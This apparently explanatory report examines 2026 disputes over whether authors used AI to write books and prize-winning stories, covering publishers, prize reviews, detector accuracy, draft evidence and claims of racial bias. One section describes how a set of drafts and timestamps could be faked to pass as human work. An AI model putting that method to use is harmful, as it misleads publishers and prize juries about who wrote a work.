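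Ballard told the Times that the writing was hers and that someone else had used AI on it without her knowledge. Publishers Weekly describes this person as a friend who was editing the book, while countercraft, quoting the Times, describes an acquaintance she had hired to edit the self-published version. In a YouTube comment that countercraft attributes to Ballard, she wrote that the friend had "changed a lot of the wording" and that she had not had time to check the changes. She also told the Times that her name was "ruined for something I didn't even personally do" and that she was pursuing legal action.

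Ballard therefore concedes that AI contributed to the text but denies that she used it or knew about it. Nobody has publicly established how much of the wording came from a model.

Ballard's explanation matters a great deal to her reputation, but it probably would not have saved her contract even if Hachette had accepted all of it. A publisher that has bought an original novel has much the same problem whether the author or the editor pasted in the chatbot's sentences. Countercraft tells authors more bluntly that they are responsible for the edits they accept. McIlroy still thought that Hachette had treated Ballard unfairly by cancelling her "without a chance to defend herself in the court of public opinion".

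The newsletter Countercraft notes that American publishers rarely do much work on a book that is already out, because they want to take over its sales before demand fades. It suspects, without inside knowledge, that Hachette gave *Shy Girl* little more than a copyedit. If so, the readers who complained may have read the prose more closely than anyone at the publisher had.

### Jerry Falade's debut

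Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry at Southern Methodist University in Dallas. His crime novel attracted fourteen bidders, and Macmillan's Minotaur Books won the auction with a two-book deal reported at $2.4 million, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026), an essay sympathetic to accused authors. *Jerry Falade Debut Novel Cancelled After $2m Deal Collapses* (Foster, 2026) puts the deal at $2 million and gives the novel's title as *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*.

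Falade's agents at Europa Content withdrew the manuscript on 29 July, about two weeks after the deal was made. Marc Gerald, the agent who had championed it, said the agency had questioned Falade about AI use while offering the book to publishers, but could no longer substantiate his answers. The agency indicated that parts of his account had changed. Gerald said the agents "feel terrible for putting this into the universe".

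This statement was about Falade's answers. SmarterArticles stresses that nobody involved said a machine had written the book, and that the deal collapsed because the agents could not vouch for its origin. Some coverage went further than the agents. In the headline of *Se cae un contrato de 2 millones* (2026), the Spanish news site Qué! called the book a novel "written by AI" but added that not even the agents confirmed it.

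Falade replied that the story, characters, scenes, humour, structure and voice all came from him, and cited time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages about the book's development. Authors accused of using AI now often offer such evidence. Drafts that change gradually over many months are hard to reconcile with a novel generated in a weekend, and messages to friends about a plot twist suggest that the author was thinking about the plot.

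Such evidence is weaker proof of who wrote the sentences. An author can discuss a scene with friends for weeks and then ask a chatbot to write it, and a chatbot can revise a chapter in stages just as a person can. Falade's records also could not answer the agency's complaint that he had changed his account, because an author could write every sentence of a novel and still be inconsistent in telling an agent how he used a chatbot.

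A later case shows that drafts may do little to settle an agent's doubts. Kathryn O'Connor Mertens had sold her debut, *Wild Horse Country*, to publishers in several countries when her agent, Sara O'Keefe of Andrew Nurnberg Associates, heard of concerns about AI. In a letter to colleagues that day, O'Keefe said that Mertens had shared eleven drafts and a notebook of character notes and plot plans, but that there was still a "significant question-mark" over the novel. Kathleen Schmidt reposted the letter from the journalist Jeff Sneider's newsletter.

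O'Keefe asked Mertens about AI before taking her on, and Mertens said categorically that she had not used it. The agency's agreement with its authors prohibits AI use. The detector Pangram apparently flagged the manuscript, but two other detectors did not. Mertens denies the allegation, and The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* reports that she cites her drafts, handwritten notes and research as proof.

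### *C'était ça ou mourir*: the accusation and the Goncourt

Orélien, a Haitian-Canadian writer, submitted his debut novel to Boréal on 12 September 2025. Its title means roughly "It was either that or die". Grasset published the book in France on 19 August 2026, and it quickly became one of the successes of the autumn season. In early September, the Académie Goncourt, which awards France's most prestigious literary prize, included it in a first selection of sixteen novels. On 21 September, the novel won the Prix du Roman Fnac, a prize run by the bookselling chain (Chauvin, 2026, *Affaire Thélyson Orélien*).

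The public accusation came with the Fnac award. An anonymous X account called "Balance ton Claude" (roughly "Turn in your Claude", after Anthropic's chatbot) alleged that AI had written almost the entire novel. An analysis with Pangram then seemed to support the claim. According to Yaktu's *Le Goncourt retire « C'était ça ou mourir » de sa sélection* (2026), Pangram's developer claimed to have no doubt that the text contained AI writing, but acknowledged that the result was statistical and carried some uncertainty. Orélien rejected the accusation.

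Boréal suspended its promotion of the book in Canada. On 25 September, four days after the Fnac prize, the Académie Goncourt removed the novel from its selection. Boursorama's *Thélyson Orélien sorti de la sélection du Goncourt* (2026) reports that by then Orélien faced accusations of plagiarism as well as AI use. The academy said the book was "in all likelihood" very largely the product of an artificial intelligence, and that it wanted to protect the integrity of the prize and promote literature written by women and men.

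The academy made the strongest claim of any gatekeeper in these three cases about who or what wrote a book, and it did so very quickly. RTL's *Un roman écrit avec l'IA ?* (2026) presented the decision as a precaution to protect the prize's reputation. A month later, in RTL's *Tout convergeait, quels que soient les détecteurs* (2026), the academy's president, Philippe Claudel, defended it as a judgement on the evidence, saying that "everything converged" whichever detector was used.

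Detectors that agree are all reacting to the same prose, though, and the largest tests of their accuracy used English texts rather than French ones. Still, a prize jury has less reason than a court to wait for certainty, because nobody has a right to be on a longlist and the academy would have found it far more awkward to withdraw the Goncourt itself in November. Kalache (2026), in *Monde du livre*, is harsher, arguing that institutions sacrificed an author to preserve their authority and that racial suspicion played a part.

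By mid-October Orélien had admitted plagiarising passages in two other texts, a short story from 2012 and an opinion piece from 2013, according to Entangled Text's *Quebec publisher keeps Thélyson Orélien novel on sale* (2026), an article on the news page of a company that sells AI writing tools. Both pieces appeared about a decade before ChatGPT, so they are not evidence that he used AI in 2025. But the plagiarism made his word less credible at a time when his defence relied heavily on it.

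### What Boréal confirmed and what Orélien concedes

Boréal supported its author for longer than the Goncourt did. On 14 October it confirmed that it would keep selling the novel, and Orélien told the news agency AFP the same day that no sentence in the book had been created by a machine.

Meanwhile, the publisher was working with Orélien to document how he had written the novel. Chauvin reports that he could not produce intermediate versions or drafts from before autumn 2025. He had submitted the manuscript that September, so the missing drafts were the ones that would have shown him writing it. By 19 October he had stopped compiling evidence, Boréal confirmed to reporters (Entangled Text, *Quebec author drops effort*, 2026).

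Boréal then commissioned an outside examination of the working files Orélien had already supplied. On 21 October, it announced that the examination had found "traces of AI tags" in the metadata of some documents. Metadata is information a file carries besides its visible text, such as when it was created and with which program. Boréal said the finding disproved Orélien's assurance that he never used AI. It said it would not reprint the novel or publish any more of his books, and appealed for an end to the personal attacks on him.

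Boréal said it could not establish how extensively the author had used AI and that there might never be a definitive answer, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian publisher Boréal cuts ties with author* (2026). It did not say that AI had written the novel. Brinsa's *A Publisher Has Lost Trust in Its Novelist Over AI* reports that Boréal also did not identify the examiner, reproduce the tags or explain the method.

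Without those details, outsiders cannot tell what the tags mean. Pasting in a chatbot's notes on Haitian history might leave a trace in the file, and so might pasting in a chapter the chatbot wrote. Brinsa wants to know which operation produced the tags and whether the examiner linked them to passages in the published book. He also cites a 2024 review in which NIST, the American standards institute, warned that people can alter metadata without leaving a sign and that metadata alone does not reliably identify where something came from. Still, unlike a detector's score, the tags come from the files themselves and do not depend on how the prose sounds.

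News reports differed in how confidently they described the finding. Reuters' *Canadian publisher says Thelyson Orelien used AI to write award-winning book* (2026) said Boréal had found that he used AI to write the novel, and Euronews' *Affaire Thélyson Orélien* (2026) also said that AI had been used to write it. Glorieux-Stryckman (2026) was more careful in The Canadian Press's *Publisher cuts ties with Quebec author after finding evidence of AI use*, writing that, according to the publisher, the metadata showed AI use during the writing of the book. Legouge (2026) was the most cautious, describing the traces in *Cette fois, il ne s'agit plus d'un score* as important new evidence that did not yet show what the AI had done.

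Much of the difference comes from the ambiguity of the phrase "used AI to write". Boréal's evidence supports the looser meaning, that the author consulted a chatbot while composing the text himself, but many readers will have understood that a chatbot composed it.

Orélien also partly concedes the looser meaning. Before the break, he said in a statement to AFP that he had used tools for research, including on foreign idioms. After the break, he acknowledged to the newspaper Libération that he had used AI for historical research while creating the book, according to Brinsa, who cites AFP. He still denies that a machine wrote any of the prose. "The book was written by me", he said the day after Boréal's announcement, in RTL's *Le livre a été écrit par moi* (2026).

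Whether he misled his publisher depends on what he promised it. In a statement quoted by Chauvin, Boréal says he had assured it that he never used AI. If so, his own account of his research contradicts that assurance, and Boréal hardly needed the metadata to show that it was false. Brinsa paraphrases the assurance more narrowly, saying he promised that he had never used AI to create the novel. He might honestly have said that if he had only used a chatbot to look up historical facts.

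The consequences spread abroad in November, when the German publisher Rowohlt cancelled the edition of Orélien's novel it had planned for spring 2027. According to Entangled Text's *Rowohlt drops Orélien's novel* (2026), the publisher cited undisclosed use of generative AI and said that such use undermines authorship. Some AI use was undisputed by then, but there was still disagreement over whether it extended to the novel's wording.

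### What turned suspicion into action

Five gatekeepers acted in these three cases, at very different speeds:

| Gatekeeper | When it acted | What came just before | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hachette | March, after months of complaints from readers | The New York Times presented evidence of AI use | Protecting original creative expression |
| Europa Content | 29 July, about a fortnight after the auction | Parts of Falade's account changed, the agency indicated | It could not substantiate what he had told it |
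| Académie Goncourt | 25 September, four days after the Fnac prize | An anonymous accusation, detector results and plagiarism claims | The integrity of the prize |
| Boréal | 21 October, a month after the accusation | An outside examiner found AI tags in his files | The tags contradicted his assurances |
| Rowohlt | By mid-November | Boréal's break with Orélien | Undisclosed use of generative AI |

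The strength of the evidence does not explain well how quickly each organization acted. The Goncourt academy acted fastest, relying on an anonymous accusation and software results. Boréal took a month because it waited for evidence from the author's files. Hachette had the longest warning but took no visible action until a newspaper contacted it.

A better explanation is that the publishers and the agent acted when they could no longer vouch for the author in public. Hachette could ignore a YouTube video, but if it kept *Shy Girl* on its list, it would have had to defend the book in The New York Times. Europa Content had passed Falade's assurances on to publishers, so when his account changed, its own credibility was at risk. Boréal publicly backed Orélien for weeks and stopped only after he quit supplying material and its examiner contradicted him.

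How publishers and prize juries respond also depends on how much they would have to undo. No edition of Falade's novel existed yet, and the American edition of *Shy Girl* was still weeks from publication. The Goncourt jury had fifteen other books to choose from. Boréal, however, already had a prizewinning novel in shops, and even after the break it announced only that it would not print more copies.

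### Why doubt can be enough

Copyright gives American publishers a reason to worry about whether AI wrote a book, even if they don't object to AI in principle. SmarterArticles explains that US law does not protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship. A publisher mainly buys the exclusive right to sell a novelist's text. If a model wrote a large part of it, that part may have no copyright owner, and a rival could copy it without paying. Film and translation rights would lose value for the same reason.

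A publisher usually cannot tell from a manuscript whether AI was used, so it relies on the author's account of how the book was written. If that account becomes doubtful, so does the value of the rights. This would make any publisher nervous about a $2.4 million deal, though Gerald's explanation concerned the agency's assurances, not copyright.

Copyright does not fully explain the cancellations. An author who uses a chatbot only to look up facts still writes the text and keeps the copyright, so copyright would be no reason to cancel that author's book. Boréal is also a Canadian company and Rowohlt a German one, and both gave honesty or authorship as their reason.

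In a publishing contract, an author normally makes a formal promise that the book is original and their own work. Countercraft argues that this was the real issue with *Shy Girl*, since Ballard had apparently signed a contract attesting to sole authorship, and compares the cancellation to dropping a plagiarised book. Some agreements now mention AI directly, including the one between Mertens and her agency. Using AI could breach such a clause even if it left no mark on the prose.

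The author makes such a promise to the agent, who relies on it when approaching publishers, and the first publisher relies on it when selling foreign rights. When that promise can no longer be relied on, the agent and publishers have repeated something that may be untrue. This helps explain why agents acted first in the Falade and Mertens cases, and why Rowohlt followed Boréal.

Reputation is probably a publisher's strongest reason to act before the facts are clear. Countercraft concedes that readers barely notice who published a book, but authors do, and a publisher's standing affects its books' press coverage and sales. Writers who praised a novel on its cover can feel embarrassed too. Countercraft also argues that traditional publishers increasingly depend on readers who want human work and trust someone to check for it, because AI-generated books will always be cheaper elsewhere.

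A simple calculation shows how low the bar can be. Suppose that a publisher expects to earn £50,000 from a novel, but would lose £1 million in sales, legal costs and goodwill if it kept the book and someone later proved that AI wrote it. If p is the probability of that happening, keeping the book is worth:

£50,000 − p × £1,000,000

This is negative whenever p is above 5%. The figures are invented, but any publisher that fears a scandal much more than it values one book will reach a similar result, and will drop novels that it believes are almost certainly fine. The calculation leaves out the author's loss. A bestseller is worth more to its publisher, which raises the threshold and may be part of the reason Boréal waited. Boréal may also have believed Orélien, as it said it did.

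Agents and writers' organisations want clearer communication and policies about AI use before anyone makes an accusation. Jennifer Weltz, who runs an American literary agency, told Publishers Weekly that poor communication and a lack of transparency had been "the downfall" in the *Shy Girl* case. On 13 October the Authors Guild recommended that publishers put explicit AI policies in writing. According to Brinsa, the Guild also opposes using detector results alone to accuse an author or cancel a contract, and requiring writers to install software that records them at work.

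Brinsa adds that a contract banning AI-generated prose should say whether the ban covers a chatbot's rewrite of the author's own writing. Ballard's and Orélien's cases show why such detail would help. Someone else reportedly used a chatbot to rewrite Ballard's prose, and Orélien and his publisher seem never to have agreed on whether research counted as using AI.

Clearer rules would still depend on authors answering truthfully, and the cases of 2026 gave them reasons not to. Authors who admit to some AI use at the start may never get a contract, and hiding it loses them the contract only if somebody finds out. Coral Hart, who has now written 370 novels with AI, told the Guardian in November that authors who use it should keep quiet.

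## Accusations that were rejected or remain unproven

In 2026, two literary prizes investigated claims that a chatbot had written their winning stories, and both upheld their awards. They relied mainly on the drafts, notes and time-stamped files that writers offer as proof that they did the work themselves. Many critics still trust AI detector scores more, and nobody has publicly settled the matter.

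### "The Serpent in the Grove"

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize is free to enter, and its judges do not see the entrants' names. The five regional winners each get £2,500, and the overall winner gets £5,000. The 2026 prize received 7,806 entries, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize* (2026). The Foundation announced the regional winners on 13 May, and the British literary magazine Granta published their stories online, as it had done for more than a decade. The Caribbean winner was Jamir Nazir of Trinidad. His story, "The Serpent in the Grove", is about a poor farmer who plans to murder his wife by tricking her into falling down a well.

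On 18 May the writer Nabeel S. Qureshi wrote on X that a ChatGPT-generated story had won a prestigious prize. Another user ran the text through the AI detector Pangram, which rated it 100% AI-generated. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, ran the same check and posted the result that day. He had acted on a hunch, according to Literary Hub's *A prize-winning story published in Granta was very likely written by AI*.

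Pangram then tested every regional winner since 2012. It flagged three of the five stories from 2026, one from 2025, and none from earlier years. The 2025 story, "Descend", by that year's overall winner, Sutherland, got an AI fraction of 88%. Scroll.in names the other two flagged stories from 2026 as John Edward DeMicoli's "The Bastion's Shadow" (100%) and Sharon Aruparayil's "Mehendi Nights" (88%), though Aruparayil's figure may be a mix-up with Sutherland's. Granta later said the authors had strongly rejected the accusations.

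Three flags are harder to explain as errors than one. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human stories, far more than the largest tests suggest, the chance of three or more false flags among five winners would be about 1 in 100,000. But this assumes that the errors are independent. The same panel chose all five stories, and it may have liked a kind of lyrical prose that Pangram misclassifies. People may also have started to write more like chatbots since 2022, which tests of detectors would mostly miss because they tend to use older texts that are certain to be human. So either some AI wording got into these stories or they share something that leads Pangram to misclassify them, and the scores alone are not enough to determine which.

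Some of the harshest critics were Caribbean writers. Kevin Jared Hosein, a regional winner in 2015, complained of unearned aphorisms and said the story never settles on a moment, according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). He also said Nazir had admitted that AI had modified his author photograph, and asked why someone willing to do that would stop there. This is weak evidence, because plenty of people who retouch a portrait write their own fiction. The Jamaican novelist Marlon James told people to "forget AI for a second" and look at the line "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink". His complaint was about the judges' taste, and would be just as fair if Nazir had written every word.

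Nazir says the story is his own. He told the Observer that chronic health conditions prevent him from typing for long, so he dictates and does little editing by keyboard. He says he went through six or seven drafts, often working on a phone. Because he could see so little text at once, he polished each line before starting the next, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026), which excerpts a report in Bangladesh's Daily Star. Some dictation apps now use a language model to tidy up speech, so an author could in principle end up with a model's phrasing without asking for it. The Foundation's account of its review does not mention dictation.

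Nazir also argued on LinkedIn that detectors are "completely unreliable" on highly polished human prose. That was a fair description of many detectors in 2023 and still fits some free ones, but independent tests of Pangram do not support it.

### Granta asks Claude

Granta had no say in choosing the winners. Its publisher, Sigrid Rausing, said in a statement that the magazine had shown the story to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and asked whether it was AI-generated. Claude replied that the story was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". It also picked out a few passages that did not fit the pattern, including a morning greeting and a paragraph about an acre of land. It suggested that if the story had a human core, it was in those passages, and AI had elaborated around it.

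People mocked Granta for using AI to catch AI, an irony Rausing had noticed herself. The method has some merit, because the newest models are about as good as Pangram at recognising AI prose. But Granta did not say which version of Claude it had used, and slightly older chatbots did little better than guessing. Its statement also did not mention testing Claude on older stories, such as the 2015 winners, a comparison that would have taken an afternoon. If Claude had also called those "almost certainly" AI-assisted, its assessment of Nazir would be worthless.

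"Not produced unaided" could also describe a story that Nazir drafted and a chatbot polished, which would be a different accusation from Qureshi's. Rausing wrote that the judges might have rewarded "an instance of AI plagiarism", but that the criticism of the writers might itself reflect AI bias, and that perhaps nobody would ever know. She kept the stories online while the Foundation investigated.

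### The Foundation's review

The Foundation first responded within a day. In *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize*, its director-general, Razmi Farook (2026), wrote that all the shortlisted writers had personally stated that they used no AI, and that the Foundation had confirmed this "upon further consultation". Farook added that until a reliable way of detecting AI existed, the prize "must operate on the principle of trust". In a second statement on 22 May, the Foundation promised a full review and cited a duty of care towards the writers, many of them early in their careers and facing worldwide attention for the first time.

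On 22 June, Farook (2026) announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the Foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". The Foundation had held detailed discussions with all five regional winners about how they worked, examined working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes, and consulted the judges.

The reviewers saw material that no outside critic has seen, which is a good reason to take their finding seriously. There are also reasons for caution. The Foundation had already vouched for the writers in May, so a different answer would have embarrassed both it and its judges. Its statement does not say what each writer supplied or who examined the files. (Pangram is not disinterested either, since catching a prizewinner is good publicity for a company that sells detection.)

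The Foundation's refusal to use detectors is harder to defend. Farook first said that uploading unpublished work raises problems of consent and ownership. That is a sensible objection to scanning 7,806 private entries, but a much weaker one for five stories that were already public on Granta's website and that Pangram had already scanned. The Foundation could also have asked the five writers for permission. Farook later said that detectors produce inconsistent results. That is true of detectors as a group, but it does not explain why the Foundation did not use the more accurate ones as one piece of evidence among several.

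Granta ended its partnership with the Commonwealth Short Story Prize before the Foundation published its finding that AI was not used. Somers (2026), in *Commonwealth Prize Review Concludes That "AI Was Not Used"*, reported on 23 June that the magazine had left earlier that week, and the Foundation's statement includes a reply to the decision. Granta's board cited "our own editorial integrity". According to ITWeb Africa's *AI authorship ends Granta's partnership with Commonwealth short story*, the magazine would keep the stories online but stop entering publishing partnerships in which it lacked editorial control. Brittle Paper (2026), a magazine of African literature, saw Granta's exit as a sign that clearance by a prize does not restore the industry's confidence. That may be right, but Granta's stated reason would apply whether or not Nazir used AI, because the magazine had put its name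 to stories it did not choose and could not check.

Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reported. The novelist Louise Doughty, who chaired the judges, called his story "original, poetic and deeply moving". Four days later, UnHerd (2026) still described at least three of the prize's finalists as "howlers that were most likely generated by AI". The review seems to have persuaded few who had made up their minds in May.

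### Can someone fake a set of drafts?

Evidence that a person wrote a story can be faked fairly easily. Someone with a finished AI-generated story can ask the chatbot for two successively clumsier versions, then present all three in reverse order as drafts. Handwritten notes can be produced afterwards in an evening. Timestamps are slightly harder to fake, but a person can set a computer's clock back before saving a file or use software to edit the dates later.

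A record held by someone else is much harder to fake than one the author keeps. If an author emails a chapter to a friend, the friend's account also records the date. Online word processors such as Google Docs store a history of changes on the company's servers, so an author accused in May cannot create a history for February. That history also shows how the text developed. People writing a story usually delete sentences, move paragraphs and abandon ideas, while a chatbot's text tends to appear in a block unless the author retypes it by hand. A patient author who expects an accusation could also fake the deletions and abandoned ideas.

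Interviews help show who wrote a work because an author should be able to explain why a character changed or describe an abandoned ending. Jarrel de Matas, who teaches at the University of Texas Medical Branch, told Global Voices that the medical residents he judges sometimes present their work less well in person than their written reports would suggest. But someone who didn't write a short story can study it well enough in a weekend to answer questions about it, and some good novelists are very bad at explaining their own work.

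An honest writer who revises each line on a phone before writing the next, and saves over the same file, may also leave almost no earlier drafts. Missing drafts therefore prove little by themselves, though they hurt Orélien's case.

Reviewers could learn more from drafts by running each version through Pangram, the detector that the Foundation avoided, with the author's consent and without telling the operator which came first. If Pangram classified the early drafts as human and the last as AI, someone probably used a chatbot to polish the story. If it classified every version as AI, including one emailed to a friend before ChatGPT existed, the detector would plainly be wrong about this writer, and the accused author would have a very good defence.

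### The Caine Prize

A similar dispute followed in the autumn. Brittle Paper's *BP Interview Exclusive* (2026) recounts that the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing on 6 October with "The Blue Fighter", first published in The Shallow Tales Review. The story is about a father who quits the civil service and spends money his family needs on exotic fish. Days later, The Atlantic published an article by the journalist Vauhini Vara headlined "Yet Another Literary Prizewinner Seems to Be AI". Vara wrote that the story's narrator had "all the personality of a chatbot", and Pangram had flagged almost the entire story.

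Kundizeza denied using AI. The prize's organizers investigated for a month with internal and outside experts. They interviewed the people involved, studied drafts and timestamps, and concluded that he had worked on the story for a total of 27 hours, according to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026). He kept the award and about $13,000 in prize money.

Retyping a short story takes an hour or two, so 27 hours of recorded work make it unlikely that the story came whole from a chatbot, provided the text was changing during those hours and the file wasn't just open. Someone editing a chatbot's draft at length could more plausibly have produced that record. The Caine Prize's wording excludes this possibility less firmly than the Commonwealth Foundation's did. Brittle Paper's *Caine Prize Confirms Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza as 2026 Winner After AI Review* (2026) quotes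 the prize's finding as "no evidence" of generative AI use, whereas the Foundation had said that AI was not used.

The Atlantic defended its article by noting that Pangram rated the story almost 100% AI and all 25 previous winners 100% human. This is a useful control, which Granta's statement about Claude lacked, but the sample is small. A detector with a 10% error rate could still produce no false flags in 25 stories, and Pangram may have been trained on some of the older ones. The much larger tests on other kinds of text support the magazine's position better.

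Kundizeza called the outcome "a huge relief and small measure of vindication". He also said that some people were holding on to the Pangram score, and that anyone who disputes a detector's result risks looking "anti-tech".

### Accused without a prize to investigate

Prize organizers can investigate an accusation and announce a result, but a forum moderator may ban an artist without investigating. In December 2022 a moderator of r/Art, a large art forum on Reddit, banned the illustrator Ben Moran over a painting that looked AI-generated. Moran denied using AI and offered the working file, which shows a digital painting's separate layers. The moderator dismissed the offer, replying that even if Moran had painted it, it looked so much like an AI design that it made no difference, and that a serious artist should find another style.

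The moderator's answer means that evidence of drafting could not have helped, because the offence was resembling AI. Something similar seems to happen in schools. Global Voices reports that a Trinidadian pupil deliberately makes mistakes in her coursework because a "perfect" paper would count as AI, and then loses marks for the mistakes.

Kathryn O'Connor Mertens found somebody willing to look at her drafts, but her agent still had doubts about *Wild Horse Country*. In November The Bookseller reported her denial under a headline saying that the agent had dropped the novel. Nobody has established that Mertens used AI. Her drafts and notes were similar to the evidence that had satisfied the Commonwealth Foundation. The agent and the Foundation may have responded differently because they had different things to lose. The Foundation had already honoured its writers in public, while an agent has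 to persuade publishers who may run the manuscript through a detector themselves.

H.M. Wolfe's bestselling novel *Daggermouth* came under suspicion in the summer. A study by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, which used Pangram and a search for rare expressions, suggested that the book was partly AI-generated, and The Atlantic wrote about it. Wolfe denies the claim. *AI book witch hunt* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes readers on BookTok, TikTok's community of book fans, rallying to her defence. Suspicion does not always turn readers against a writer, at least when they already like the book.

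### Does suspicion fall unequally?

NPR reports that all the authors accused in the year's prize scandals were nonwhite. "I'm not afraid to come out and say it is racism," Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the Caine Prize, told NPR. She described AI accusations as a new way of policing Black people's "humanity and intelligence". Kalache similarly places Orélien's case in a racial history in which people are too quick to suspect Black intelligence of fraud. The case of Jerry Falade, the Nigerian novelist whose American deal collapsed in July, is part of the same series.

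In November, a day after winning the Goncourt, the prize that had removed Orélien from its selection, Philippe Jaenada admitted using AI. Brittle Paper reported "questions of double standards". Whether it was a double standard depends on what each of them used AI for. The academy had concluded that AI very largely produced Orélien's novel. Orélien denies this.

The scholar Lina Abushouk, quoted by Global Voices, says that a language model asked for literary fiction set in the Caribbean produces the most probable version of it, heavy with landscape, labour and poverty. She argues that prize judges have rewarded that version for so long that a machine can now reproduce it. If so, the work of human writers who have learned what wins prizes will look machine-written. James O'Sullivan, who studies literature with computers, warned that false accusations will affect writers whose style overlaps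 with AI prose for reasons unrelated to AI.

Abushouk's argument also suggests that bias helped Nazir win. She compares the win to Faber's reception of Amos Tutuola in the 1950s, when the publisher celebrated the Nigerian novelist because his English seemed "wrong" and therefore authentic. On this view, the judges accepted incoherence in a Caribbean story that they would not have forgiven in a European one. Such bias would explain why the story won, but not why people suspected it of involving AI.

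In *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* (2026), ML Kejera, who was shortlisted in 2020, tested the claim that these prizes reward a formula by rereading every winning story since 2012. Most had reflective characters and little plot, and many dwelt on distant loved ones. They also got to the point within two paragraphs, which Kejera attributes to volunteer readers having hundreds of entries to read. But they included magical realism, a story told backwards and one piece of science fiction, and Kejera concluded that they "could hardly be called formulaic". As a former shortlistee, Kejera is hardly a neutral judge, but the stories do vary in form.

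Kejera also points out that The Atlantic cited "stereotypes about African life common among outsiders" as corroboration in its case against Kundizeza. This kind of evidence is hard to use fairly because the accuser has to decide that a man living in Zimbabwe has described the country as a foreigner would, and accusers are unlikely to apply the same test to a story set in Ohio.

Pangram scores a text without using the author's name, so the score would be the same if the author were white. This is the usual reply to the charge of bias, and it is a good answer to the claim that the software itself discriminates. It doesn't answer NPR's other question, which is who decides which texts to check. The Caine Prize is for African writing, so any winner it has to investigate will be African. After the first accusation, Pangram tested every Commonwealth winner since 2012. If nobody tests the winners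 of comparable American or British prizes as carefully, Caine and Commonwealth winners will be overrepresented among the suspects even if the detector never makes a mistake.

People also cite facts about the author. Vincenzo Barney (2026) wrote in UnHerd that four of the five Commonwealth winners had left so little trace in print or online that one might wonder whether they existed. But a prize that is free to enter and judged anonymously will naturally have winners with no publishing record. Erica Wagner of the Observer noticed that Nazir's first message to her was misspelled and ungrammatical, and wondered what that suggested about his polished story. It may suggest something, but the same reasoning would count against almost anyone who writes careful English elsewhere but careless messages on LinkedIn, and it counts most against people whose everyday English is nonstandard.

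The accused are more varied than the prize cases alone may suggest. Pangram flagged DeMicoli, who is Maltese, but neither Lisa-Anne Julien, a Trinidad-born writer living in South Africa, nor the New Zealander Holly Ann Miller. Outside the prizes, accusations have also involved American non-fiction and romantic fantasy. This neither refutes nor confirms Wakatama, because a handful of famous cases cannot establish a rate.

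### What the studies measure

Kejera, like many critics of detectors, cites the 2023 finding that they were biased against non-native English writers. That finding is probably out of date for the leading tools. The tests on admissions essays suggested this, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no false positives on non-native writing.

These tests still do not quite cover the writers in question. An applicant's essay in a second language differs from literary fiction by a Trinidadian or Zimbabwean writer, who may have grown up with and always used a form of English other than the American or British standard. Orélien wrote in French. A fair test for Nazir would use several hundred Caribbean short stories from before 2022, preferably ones that were never online.

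An accurate detector could also produce unequal results. If second-language writers use chatbots more often to correct their grammar, even an error-free detector will flag them more often, and a ban on all AI help will hurt them more. De Matas described such use sympathetically, telling Global Voices that AI lets people get past linguistic barriers.

The best experiment on how readers react to an author's identity tested disclosed rather than suspected AI use. In *Penalizing Transparency*, Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025) showed 1,970 people the same human-written news article on health. They varied the author's photograph, name, pronouns and biography to make the author appear Asian, Black or white, and a man, a woman or non-binary. Half the versions included a line saying that the article "was created with assistance from Artificial Intelligence (AI) tools". Participants rated the article's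 trustworthiness, comprehensiveness and writing quality on seven-point scales, and said how likely they were to share it.

Participants rated the article lower when it disclosed AI help. The drop was small, under 0.15 points, and did not differ significantly by the author's race or gender. Only 1.1% guessed that the study was about demographic bias, so participants were probably not hiding their prejudices to please the researchers.

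However, the study was too small to rule out a meaningful difference. Each combination of race and disclosure had about 330 raters. If ratings vary by about one point from person to person, the gap between two groups' penalties would have to exceed roughly 0.2 points to be distinguishable from chance, and that is more than the whole penalty. The researchers could have missed a penalty twice as large for Black authors as for white authors.

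Cheong and colleagues also gave the article to two language models, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B, for 1,260 ratings each. Both rated it lower when AI help was disclosed, by 0.11 and 0.13 points. Unlike the human raters' scores, the models' scores also varied with the author's race or gender. Without the disclosure, GPT-4o-mini rated Black authors 0.14 points above Asian authors, and Qwen rated women 0.13 points above men. Disclosure largely removed these advantages, so the groups each model had favoured lost the most from it. Both models are small and date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result qualifies the reply that software does not receive authors' names. Pangram does not need a name, but a chatbot processes whatever the user pastes in, including the byline.

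None of this measures what happened to Nazir or Kundizeza. The participants read a news article, not fiction, and it carried an open, modest admission of AI use. Nobody asked them whether they suspected a writer who denied using AI.

### What a study of real accusations would need

Researchers would have to begin with all the works that could have drawn an accusation, not only the famous cases. That might mean every story longlisted for several dozen prizes over three years, in both rich and poor countries, or every debut novel from the larger publishers. For each work, they would record the author's background, first language and publishing history, and whether anyone publicly accused the author of using AI.

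They would then need to run every text through the same detector, without its author's name, to compare works that look equally like AI. If stories by African and British authors had similar scores but the African ones drew twice as many accusations, the bias would lie in whom people choose to check or denounce. If accusations simply followed the scores, they would need to test whether the detector is equally accurate for both groups, using texts from each that are known to be human-written. They would also need to study gatekeepers' responses separately, because prize organizers might investigate everyone fairly even if the public's accusations were unfair.

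If 2% of authors in one group faced an accusation and 4% in another, a study would need more than 1,100 authors in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far more than the main literary prizes honour in a year.

An experiment would be quicker. Researchers could give readers the same short story under different names and biographies, without mentioning AI at first, and then ask how likely it is that a chatbot wrote it. They could also show some readers a detector score of 60% and test whether they treat it as stronger evidence of AI use when the author's name is Zimbabwean than when it is English.

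## Disputes over AI in visual art, photography and book covers

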